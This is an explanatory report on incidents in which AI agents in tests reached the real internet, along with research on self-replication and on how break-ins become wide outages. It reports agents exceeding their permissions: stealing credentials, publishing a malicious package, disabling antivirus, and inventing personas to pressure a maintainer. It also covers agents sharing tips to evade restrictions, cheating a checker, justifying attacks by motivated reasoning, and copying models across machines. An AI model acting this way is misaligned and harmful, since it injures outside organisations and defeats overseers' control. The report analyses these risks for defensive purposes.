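After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations. In each test, an agent had to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's network. The agent was told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the tests. Anthropic had also switched off the filters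 that normally block dangerous hacking.

Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which happened to share a name with the fictional one. The agents took credentials and got into a live database. All four eventually recognised that the company was real, and none stopped because of it. The agents exchanged nothing, but they had the same model, task and misleading company name, and a security team that noticed four such similar intruders might well have suspected a coordinated attack.

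A Mythos 5 agent reached more victims by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, for the fictional company to install. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The agent took the security company's credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems, though the company had not been a target when the agent published the package. The attack spread without help from other agents because many organisations use the same repository.

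In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real. Its stopping may have been luck, because it usually carried on attacking when Anthropic restarted it from points in the same run.

Anthropic also found a fourth case that its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. The four cases involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Claude did not try to contact another agent in any of them.

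According to CBS News, Meta has disclosed that its models also reached outside networks during internal tests. CBS describes the incidents at Meta and Anthropic as apparently smaller in scope than OpenAI's, but doesn't report how many of Meta's agents took part or whether they communicated.

### Accounts left for other agents

A test in July was a mixed case. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

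The worst of these runs lasted 34.5 hours. SC Media reports that the agent noticed a link between a real developer's email address and records in its sandbox, and wrongly concluded that adding malicious code to the developer's project would get it into the simulated network. It hid the code behind a genuine bug fix, then invented people to vouch for it and press the project's maintainer to accept it. Another GitHub user tested the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainer, who rejected the code.

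Anderson describes this as agents coordinating while they pressured a maintainer. But AISI attributes the pressure to one agent posing as several people, so blocking messages between agents would not have prevented it.

Agents did help one another in other runs. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that one agent left a working GitHub credential in a public place as part of its own attack. Agents in separate runs found it, took over the account, and left each other instructions in a shared repository. The agent that left the credential also got its code to run on at least 53 temporary machines that GitHub uses for automatic updates, though AISI found no sign that it got any further.

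AISI noticed all this only when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped every run within an hour.

### Six weeks on a German wiki

The largest of these groups did the least damage. In May 2026, agents began posting on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German site for programmers that anyone could edit. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* counts about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents used 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), although one agent may have used several.

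The researchers who found the posts think the agents were doing a timed web search task. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, and they found a way around this restriction. They shared answers, which saved time, and tips for getting past other restrictions. Some also discussed how to attack the wiki or pose as its moderators.

The wiki's administrator thought the posts were spam. For five days he deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. When the agents noticed that he was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made copies with names starting with "ZZZ". They also replaced the front page with their own links nine times, and the administrator restored it each time. Their activity suddenly stopped on June 22, probably because OpenAI had intervened,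 though Willison notes one last burst of edits on July 1 and 2.

This case is the best evidence that communication makes unwanted behaviour last longer. A lone agent can restore a deleted page, but only until its run ends. On the wiki, new agents could find what earlier ones had left and continue from there, so the activity lasted about six weeks without any single agent needing to run that long.

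### The cases side by side

| Case | Agents | Did they exchange anything? | Task | Safeguards off | Harm | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | 4 separate runs | No | Find a secret in a fictional company | Hacking filters | Stolen credentials, access to a live database | Anthropic, in a later search |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | 1 | No | Same | Same | Package ran on 15 systems, stolen credentials | PyPI removed the package; Anthropic later found the cause |
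| Anthropic, research model | 1 | No | Same | Same | Break-in at one company | Anthropic, in a later search |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | 1 | No | Same | Same | Break-ins at outside systems | Anthropic, in a second search |
| AISI | 10 runs out of 122 | Some reused accounts and left instructions | Break into a simulated network | Hacking filters | No serious harm found | AISI's security team, a GitHub user and the maintainer |
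| German wiki | 3,700 names | Answers, links and tips | Timed web search | Unknown | Thousands of unwanted posts | The administrator, OpenAI, then outside researchers |

The table doesn't show that damage grows with the number of agents. The agents on the wiki caused a nuisance, while a single agent got malicious code onto 15 systems. The hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face attack got deeper into one company than any agent in the table seems to have, but they also ran on a different model and had more time.

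Some commentators have described OpenAI's agents as "civilisations". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thinks this draws attention away from an avoidable failure of security and governance, according to Khaleej Times' *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026). The cases at Anthropic and AISI support his view, because closing the internet connection would have prevented them whether or not the agents could communicate. His view fits the wiki case less well, because OpenAI had tried to stop those agents from writing to the internet and they taught one another ways around its restrictions.

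### How often lone agents attack

AISI later built 100 simulated scenarios based on its own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested agents one at a time to see whether they would attack outsiders to pass a difficult hacking test. Earlier attempts at the test had failed, and the agent could reach what looked like the real internet.

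Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 32%. The rate was 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% or less for the other four models. None of these agents had peers to encourage it. With a model like Mythos 5, coordination can't add much to the share of agents that attack under these conditions, because most of them do so alone, but it could add a lot with GPT-5.6 Sol.

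Instructions also make a large difference to how agents behave. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to misbehave and added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with unsanctioned attacks fell from 26 out of 50 to 4 out of 49. A comparison between a group and a lone agent is therefore weak evidence about the effect of coordination unless both have the same model and instructions.

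Lone agents can't justify an attack by pointing to their peers, as some agents did at Hugging Face, but they find other ways to justify one. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It always got an automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that reply as approval.

Mythos 5 tended to convince itself that its victims were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the moment before it attacked the maintainer and edited its summary of its own earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 still attacked every time, although when asked directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They call this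 "motivated reasoning", and Anthropic found much the same in its own cases. If an agent can persuade itself this easily, encouragement from other agents may do little to make an attack more likely.

Sharing could still matter, because many lone agents fail for practical reasons. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, it was usually because something had blocked it, not because it thought the attack was wrong. In the simulations, agents often got stuck trying to open an email or GitHub account. In AISI's real incident, agents took over an account another agent had left behind.

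Suppose 30 out of 100 agents are willing to attack, but each has only a 10% chance of opening the account it needs. If they work alone, about three of them will be able to attack. If they share accounts, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 will open an account (1 − 0.9³⁰), which lets all 30 attack. Sharing accounts therefore raises the average number of attacks from three to about 29, without making any agent more willing to attack. Nobody has measured how large this effect is in practice.

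One weakness of the simulations is that some models notice them. Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of its runs, which makes its 60% attack rate more credible.

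### When agents urge each other on

Agents can also turn to hacking during ordinary office work. In March 2026, before any of these incidents became public, Irregular tested agents in a fictional company's network. Its *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes three scenarios, two of them with a pair of agents.

In one case, a user asked for a fact from a restricted document. An analyst agent reported that it didn't have access. The lead agent kept demanding new attempts and eventually ordered the analyst to exploit every flaw it could find. The analyst found a flaw in the document system, gave itself administrator access and fetched the document. Neither agent's instructions mentioned hacking, but a person had told the lead agent "Do not take no for an answer!" The lead agent passed that pressure on to the analyst and increased it after each failure.

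In the second pair, one agent wrote social media posts and the other reviewed them. A malicious user asked for a post that included a password and claimed that management had approved it. In most runs, the agents refused. In others, the writer persuaded the reviewer, and after a security filter blocked the post, the two sometimes worked out how to disguise the password. Until the writer persuaded it, the reviewer was a safeguard that a writer working alone would not have had.

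In the remaining scenario, a lone agent ran a backup server. Someone asked it to download a file, but the antivirus software blocked the file as malware. The agent usually gave up then, but in one run it found an administrator's password, turned off the antivirus software and finished the download. The only encouragement it had to persist was an instruction not to accept errors.

These scenarios show that agents can push one another into an attack, but not how often this happens, because Irregular doesn't report how many runs it did. Irregular also didn't test a lone agent on the restricted document task with equally forceful instructions, so such instructions alone may have had the same effect as the second agent.

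Agents in a group can also object to each other's behavior. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a group of Google DeepMind agents that worked on mathematical problems, with an official message board, private messages and a library of successful answers. One agent discovered a way to exploit the system that checked their work. Cheating emerged in the group, but other agents later challenged it without outside prompting. The group had a tool for reporting problems, which may have made objecting easier, even though nobody was actively monitoring the reports. Some of the Hugging Face agents, by contrast, saw no way to warn a person.

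Limiting the spread of bad ideas may not always be as easy as Papadopoulos and colleagues found. Anderson also cites Weckbecker and colleagues, who studied how agents might influence one another through subliminal associations, without openly stating the idea. He thinks such influence would be much harder to filter or monitor.

### Why the incidents can't settle it

Agents that use a message board may differ from other agents before they read any messages. Anderson cautions that the agents that found the Hugging Face board were mainly those already inclined to cheat, and he thinks this caution also applies to the AISI case.

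A harmless board could look dangerous simply because agents that already want to cheat are more likely to find it. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 agents are looking for a way to cheat, and that half of them find the board, compared with 1% of the other 900. Suppose also that 40% of the would-be cheats attack another company and 1% of the rest do, whether or not they have seen the board. About 34% of the board's users will then attack, compared with 3% of the agents that never found it, even though the board has no effect.

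The timing of the Hugging Face attack is better evidence that messages affected what agents did. Most agents already on the board joined the attack within hours of learning about a way in, so differences between agents that used the board and those that didn't can't explain the change in behavior. But they may have joined because they now had a working method, rather than because their peers persuaded them.

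Most of these cases also come from tests in which companies or AISI had removed safeguards and told agents to hack something, so they provide little evidence of how often agents attack during ordinary work, alone or in groups.

The public record is also incomplete. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said nothing publicly about the wiki for weeks after it found out. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in that incident report, and that OpenAI had disclosed relevant incidents. Volunteers have since found agents' messages on more sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) and Fortune (2026).

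Public web searches for agents' messages probably make coordination look more common than it is, because they find agents that communicate. A lone agent that breaks in quietly leaves no such messages, and its victim may not notice the break-in. When Anthropic contacted the organisations in its first three cases, neither of the two it could reach had detected the intrusion. However, a company that looks for break-ins one run at a time could miss connections between them.

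Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same model the same task in three versions: alone, with a file of technical tips from earlier runs, and with a live message board. If the tips led to as many attacks as the board did, information would be the main cause. If the board led to more, persuasion or teamwork would also be contributing. Researchers would need about 80 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of runs with an attack. The message board version would require about 80 separate groups, because agents that read one another's messages don't provide independent results.

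## Can a break-in become a wide outage?

Most break-ins don't stop anything outside the organisation that was broken into. To cause a wide outage, an intruder usually has to take control of a system that others depend on and then stop or corrupt it. The damage also has to spread to other systems, and engineers have to be unable to restore service quickly. The July agents got administrator-level access at Hugging Face, which much of the AI industry relies on, but didn't use it to stop anything.

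The chances of getting through these four stages multiply. If, to use invented figures, an intruder has a one in ten chance at each stage, one break-in in 10,000 becomes a wide outage. Guaranteeing success at any one stage would raise that to 10 in 10,000, while doubling the chance at all four would raise it to 16 in 10,000. Agents could therefore increase the danger a lot by being somewhat better at every stage. Real stages aren't independent, though, since a company that neglects one precaution has often neglected the others.

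### What stops an intruder at each stage

If a company supplies appointment software to 500 hospitals, an intruder who steals a receptionist's password can read one hospital's appointments, but an intruder who controls the company's release system can change the software at all 500. Separated networks make it harder to reach the release system from an ordinary office computer. If two people must approve each release, one stolen account isn't enough to send out a change.

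An intruder who gets that far could send out a change that crashes the program. If the supplier releases updates in stages, starting with five hospitals and waiting a day, the crash would affect five hospitals instead of 500. But staged updates don't catch harmful code that stays inactive until the waiting period is over.

Whether the damage spreads within a hospital depends on what else the affected computers can reach. If the appointment desk's computers fail, X-ray machines that share their network and administrator's password may fail too. Identical software helps the attacker here, because a method that works on one machine works on the rest.

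Recovery depends on backups that the intruder couldn't reach. An offline copy survives an attack that wipes everything on the network, but someone still has to restore it at each hospital. Staff who can run a clinic from paper lists give the engineers time to do this, though they will see fewer patients. A hospital that has never practised this may not have the lists when it needs them.

### Three wide failures

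The best-known examples of rapid, widespread failure show how large the damage can be and what made it spread, though none of them involved AI agents.

| | Morris worm, 1988 | NotPetya, 2017 | CrowdStrike update, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A student's experiment | An attack on Ukraine | A supplier's mistake |
| Reach | About 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet | More than 60 countries | 8.5 million Windows computers |
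| Estimated cost | $100,000 to $10 million | More than $10 billion | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies |
| Recovery | A few days, or about a week at some sites | Ten days to rebuild one shipping company's systems, longer for some victims | About 97% of machines back within six days |

The cost estimates come from the US General Accounting Office, the White House and the insurer Parametrix, and don't all cover the same kinds of loss. The number of computers the Morris worm reached is also a rough guess.

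Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wanted his worm to spread quietly. Before installing itself, the worm checked whether a copy was already running on the machine. Morris worried that administrators would fake a positive result, so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, because a machine reached 70 times would collect about ten extra copies, and each copy used computing power while it looked for more machines. The worm deleted nothing, but it slowed many computers until they were useless. Programmers found ways to stop it within about a day. A friend of Morris's had also sent out instructions, but they arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network.

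The NotPetya attack began with M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. Attackers took control of its update system and, from April 2017, hid a backdoor in some of the updates. On June 27 they used the backdoor to deliver a program that made computers unusable while posing as ransomware. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military.

Once inside a company, NotPetya spread on its own, using a flaw in Windows and passwords it found on infected machines. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in March, but passwords from one unprotected computer could give access to others that had the fix. The program brought down one large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. It spread abroad through the internal networks of international companies that did business in Ukraine.

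One of those companies was Maersk, which runs a large share of the world's container shipping. It lost nearly all of the servers that controlled sign-in to its network. One server in Ghana survived as an offline backup only because a power cut had happened to disconnect it before the attack. Maersk then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. According to its chairman, staff working by hand kept volumes at about 80% of normal.

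CrowdStrike's security software runs so deep inside Windows that a fault in it can crash the whole computer. On July 19, 2024, the company sent a small configuration file to its customers all at once. The file required 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20, and computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many of the crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so someone had to repair them by hand.

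CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. That was fewer than 1% of the world's total, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main rivals recovered faster. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected computers first and checked the results, about 85,000 would have crashed. It now releases such files in stages.

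### Which of these routes could agents use?

NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update reached their victims through software the victims trusted. Agents have already tried this route in AISI's simulations, and the malicious package that a Mythos 5 agent published during an Anthropic test ran on 15 real systems.

The agent reached only 15 systems, far short of 8.5 million, because it had published a new package that almost nobody had a reason to install. To match NotPetya, it would have needed to control a program that thousands of companies already used, and to cause damage instead of collecting credentials. But an attacker with that control doesn't need a group of agents, because the supplier's own update system spreads the attack.

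A group would be more useful earlier, in finding a supplier with weak protection. Suppose 200 suppliers each have a 1% chance of leaving their release system open to attack. An agent that tries one supplier will probably fail, but if 200 agents each try a different one, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets in (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). This advantage comes from the number of agents and doesn't require them to communicate.

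Agents could also cause an accident like CrowdStrike's. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security fixes and can write to files throughout a company's devices. In the example, a malicious insider misuses the agent, but the same permissions would let it install a faulty fix on all those devices at once. That would normally stop only one company, but it would stop many if the agent worked for a supplier that manages its customers' computers.

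An attacker can also cause a wide outage by flooding a shared service with traffic, without first breaking into it. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* describes the Mirai botnet, which hijacked routers, cameras and other household devices. In 2016, criminals used it against Sony's PlayStation Network and ended up overwhelming Dyn, a large domain name system provider. Many users in the United States and parts of Europe could not reach Amazon, PayPal or Twitter, although the attackers had not broken into any of them.

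Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who studied Mirai, told Engadget that people had to do extra work to adapt it to each new kind of chip. He expects AI to take over some of that work and "change the economics between attackers and defenders", but not to make new kinds of attack possible. Existing kinds are still a concern because they have already taken down much of the web for part of a day.

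### Where coordination could matter

Coordination would help attacking agents most with timing. Suppose a shop has two payment providers, and each fails on one day in 1,000 for unrelated reasons. Both will fail on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. A group of agents with access to both providers could shut them down at the same time. Independent agents might also get into both, but the first to succeed would probably act at once or get caught, and the shop would still have its other provider.

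Attacking many targets at once also slows recovery, because the same specialists have to help all the victims. If a country has 50 teams that can each rebuild one victim's systems in ten days, 50 victims will all be running again in ten days. With 500 victims, the last will wait 100 days. An attack that would be a nuisance to a single victim can therefore cause a long outage of essential services if enough of the victims provide them. Independent agents could also cause these delays, but a coordinator could make them worse by choosing victims that rely on the same few specialists.

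Rapid retries help an agent less at this point than during the break-in. An agent that typed the wrong command can try again, but retrying can't restore access after a company disconnects the system. Retries by ordinary programs may do more to prolong the outage, as they did when Microsoft's email service failed in November.

Groups do have an advantage in rebuilding access after defenders remove it. In July, one set of agents regained control of OpenAI's repository with a key that earlier agents had left behind. Suppose intruders control 1,000 machines, defenders clean 90% of them each day, and the intruders use each remaining machine to bring their total back up tenfold by the next morning. They will have 1,000 machines again every morning. If defenders clean 95%, the number halves each day, and only one machine is left after ten days. Defenders can get the same result by cleaning every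 machine in one operation, which is why companies sometimes disconnect whole networks while they repair them.

### Can agents copy themselves?

Most agents run on an AI company's servers, and the company can switch them off. Agents that copied their own model to other machines would be harder to stop, because defenders would have to find every copy. NotPetya wrecked networks around the world without any AI, so a wide outage doesn't require this ability. The ability matters mainly because it could keep an attack going after the first machines had gone offline.

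The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the component skills with a set of tasks called RepliBench, which includes buying cloud computing power and passing the identity checks that financial services require. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

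AISI cautions that, despite this result, models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where they would have to complete several actions in a row without anyone noticing. The tasks are simplified, and models did worst at the later stages, installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access. Even a 60% chance of completing each of four stages would give only a 13% chance of completing them all (0.6⁴). AISI says a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, but success on every task wouldn't prove that it can. AISI had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

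Newer experiments have tested the whole sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the safety group Palisade Research told agents to break into a machine, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. In one demonstration, an open-weight model called Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next machine, and the three transfers took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

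The success rate for making one working copy has risen quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, managed it in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. GPT-5 never managed it, but GPT-5.4 did in 33% of runs. These closed models copied an open model because they had no access to their own files. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of runs. All the rates exclude runs in which the model refused, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82 runs, so they are less useful for predicting what closed models would do with their safeguards on.

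The experiment also shows a drawback of dividing work. With the open models, the agent that broke in handed the copying to a second agent, because one agent might have run out of room for its history. For the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, more runs failed at this handoff than at any other point. The first agent got full control of the target in 64% of runs, but the second found the files it had to copy in only 26%. With closed models, a single agent could do both parts.

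Air and colleagues used easy targets, each with one deliberately placed flaw and no defences, and the successful chain ran on machines with expensive data-centre chips. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compares such test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks even moderate monitoring would make the outcome much less frightening, because sending 100 gigabytes to each new victim is so conspicuous.

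Smaller models reduce that problem but don't remove it. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That is more than 100,000 times the size of NotPetya's main file, which was less than half a megabyte.

### Whether the copies would keep spreading

One successful chain doesn't mean that copies would multiply. If each copy makes *m* attempts before someone removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it produces an average of

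*R* = *m* × *p*

new copies. The number grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's success rate fell to 9% on the second machine and 6% on the third. At 6%, each copy would need about 17 attempts to replace itself.

The time per copy also matters. The chain across three continents averaged about 54 minutes per step. If *R* were 2 and every step took that long, one copy would lead to a generation of about a million after 20 steps, or 18 hours. If each step took three days, the same growth would take 60 days, which might be long enough to publish and install a fix. If defenders kept *R* at 0.9, one copy would lead to an average of nine others before the spread died out. Both growth examples assume that suitable machines never run out, which is unlikely for a model that needs a data-centre chip.

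In October 2026, Anthropic tested a way around the shortage of chips by running a small Google model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. The 15 boxes together ran one model, so the test did not show agents dividing work. Anthropic's models also replicated across a simplified test network.

Only GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process there, and Anthropic had removed some of the security steps, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual tasks but struggled to combine them. Qwen3.6-27B, which is in that size range, did succeed in May, but only in a third of its attempts against easy targets, so it wasn't reliable either. Anthropic said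 that parts of the process could take days on weak hardware. It didn't demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, which would give the copies much more computing power.

Bailey told Engadget that the break-in step in Anthropic's test was trivial and that he didn't find the evidence of adaptation compelling. The experiment is stronger evidence that hijacked household devices can run a capable model than that the model could hijack them. Anthropic thinks the realistic worst case is a "swarm of different models" on different hardware. Such a swarm would be less likely than identical copies to all fail at the same obstacle, but no experiment covered here has tested one.

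### What experts and official bodies have claimed

Anthropic forecasts that small models will be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027, though he accepts that Anthropic may know more than he does. Both estimates cover only when models will have this ability, not when anyone will use it or how much damage would follow.

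Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm could take over the entire internet goes much further than what those experiments showed. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Anthropic's post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). In the same article, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said nobody yet knows how likely AI models are to spread by themselves. She thinks it is possible but not guaranteed.

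Official assessments are more cautious, though the Hugging Face attack has already made one outdated. The International AI Safety Report 2026 said that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported", as quoted by TechInformed. According to Black Hat MEA's summary, *What cyber practitioners should take from the world’s biggest AI risk review*, models lost track of long attacks and couldn't recover from simple errors without help.

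The same report found extensive evidence that AI could help attackers at several steps. The evidence was particularly strong for finding software flaws, but this is not a forecast of a wide outage. According to ASIS International, the report also warned that relevant information is often classified, especially when it concerns states. A lack of public reports is therefore weaker evidence about government hackers than about criminals.

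The May 2026 guidance from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States says that a single compromised agent can cause "cascading failures" by spreading false information or exploiting other agents' trust, and that the resulting large-scale misbehaviour could be hard to contain. This claim is about what can happen within a system of connected agents. The guidance supports it with invented scenarios, such as agents that keep handing one another unclear tasks until they exhaust the system's resources, and doesn't estimate how often such failures will occur.

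The agencies' recommendations are stricter than current practice at many companies. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also recommend separating agents from one another, increasing their freedom in stages and keeping a way to return a system to a known good state. Until standards improve, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, according to the text Cybersecurity Dive quotes.

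Limiting agents to low-risk tasks would prevent some accidents but wouldn't restrain an attacker who runs their own agents. Separated networks and tested backups help against both accidents and attacks. They would have helped Maersk too, which had to rebuild its network using data from a server in Ghana that survived the attack only because a power cut had taken it offline.
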